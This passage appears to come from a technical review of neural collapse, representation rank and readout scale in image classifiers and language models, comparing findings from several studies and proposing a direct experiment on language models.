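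Masarczyk and colleagues ran one test with squared error on the softmax probabilities of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. High temperature lowered the rank only from 99 to 95 and raised the OOD loss from 10 to 20 per cent. They attribute the smaller effect to untuned hyperparameters, but it could equally arise because the bias depends on the loss function.

Atanasov and colleagues found that rich training often matches or improves accuracy. This is compatible with worse transfer, because they tested on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, while Masarczyk and colleagues probed on a different dataset. The features that a network discards at high temperature may be useless for its own task but valuable for another. However, low-rank MNIST models tend to generalise worse, which is some evidence against a general claim that low rank is harmless.

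### What language models show

In a language model with 768 hidden units and 50,257 tokens, the readout limits the logits to rank 768, so they cannot reach rank $C-1 = 50{,}256$. The model also cannot arrange the tokens at the equal angles that neural collapse requires, because that takes 50,256 dimensions.

*The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that, despite this limit, a narrow readout can set the probabilities of a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, even if its weights are random. As with the rank-2 classifier, softmax can turn low-rank logits into accurate probabilities for the outcomes that matter.

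Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for a relaxed form of neural collapse in 230 language models trained on TinyStories. Their version requires the class averages to be spread evenly over a sphere instead of separated by equal angles. The properties of collapse developed together as validation performance improved, and some of their relationship with performance remained after accounting for model size.

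Full collapse would nevertheless harm a language model, because its hidden state has to carry information about the context as well as the next token's category. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) covers 14 models, in which differences between contexts of the same token account for 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in the representations, and differences between token categories for only 4 to 12 per cent. For two categories, the paper proves a lower limit on the spread within each category. This limit grows with the information that the context carries about the token beyond its category. A model can therefore move towards collapse as it improves without ever reaching it.

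None of these language-model results comes from varying the initial logit norm, and Masarczyk and colleagues list testing only image classifiers as a limitation of their work. In the muP experiments on language models, changing only the readout's initial scale barely affected validation loss, but similar loss does not guarantee similar hidden features, as the image classifiers show. A direct test would train otherwise identical language models from several readout scales, then compare the rank of their hidden states and how well those states transfer to a different kind of text.
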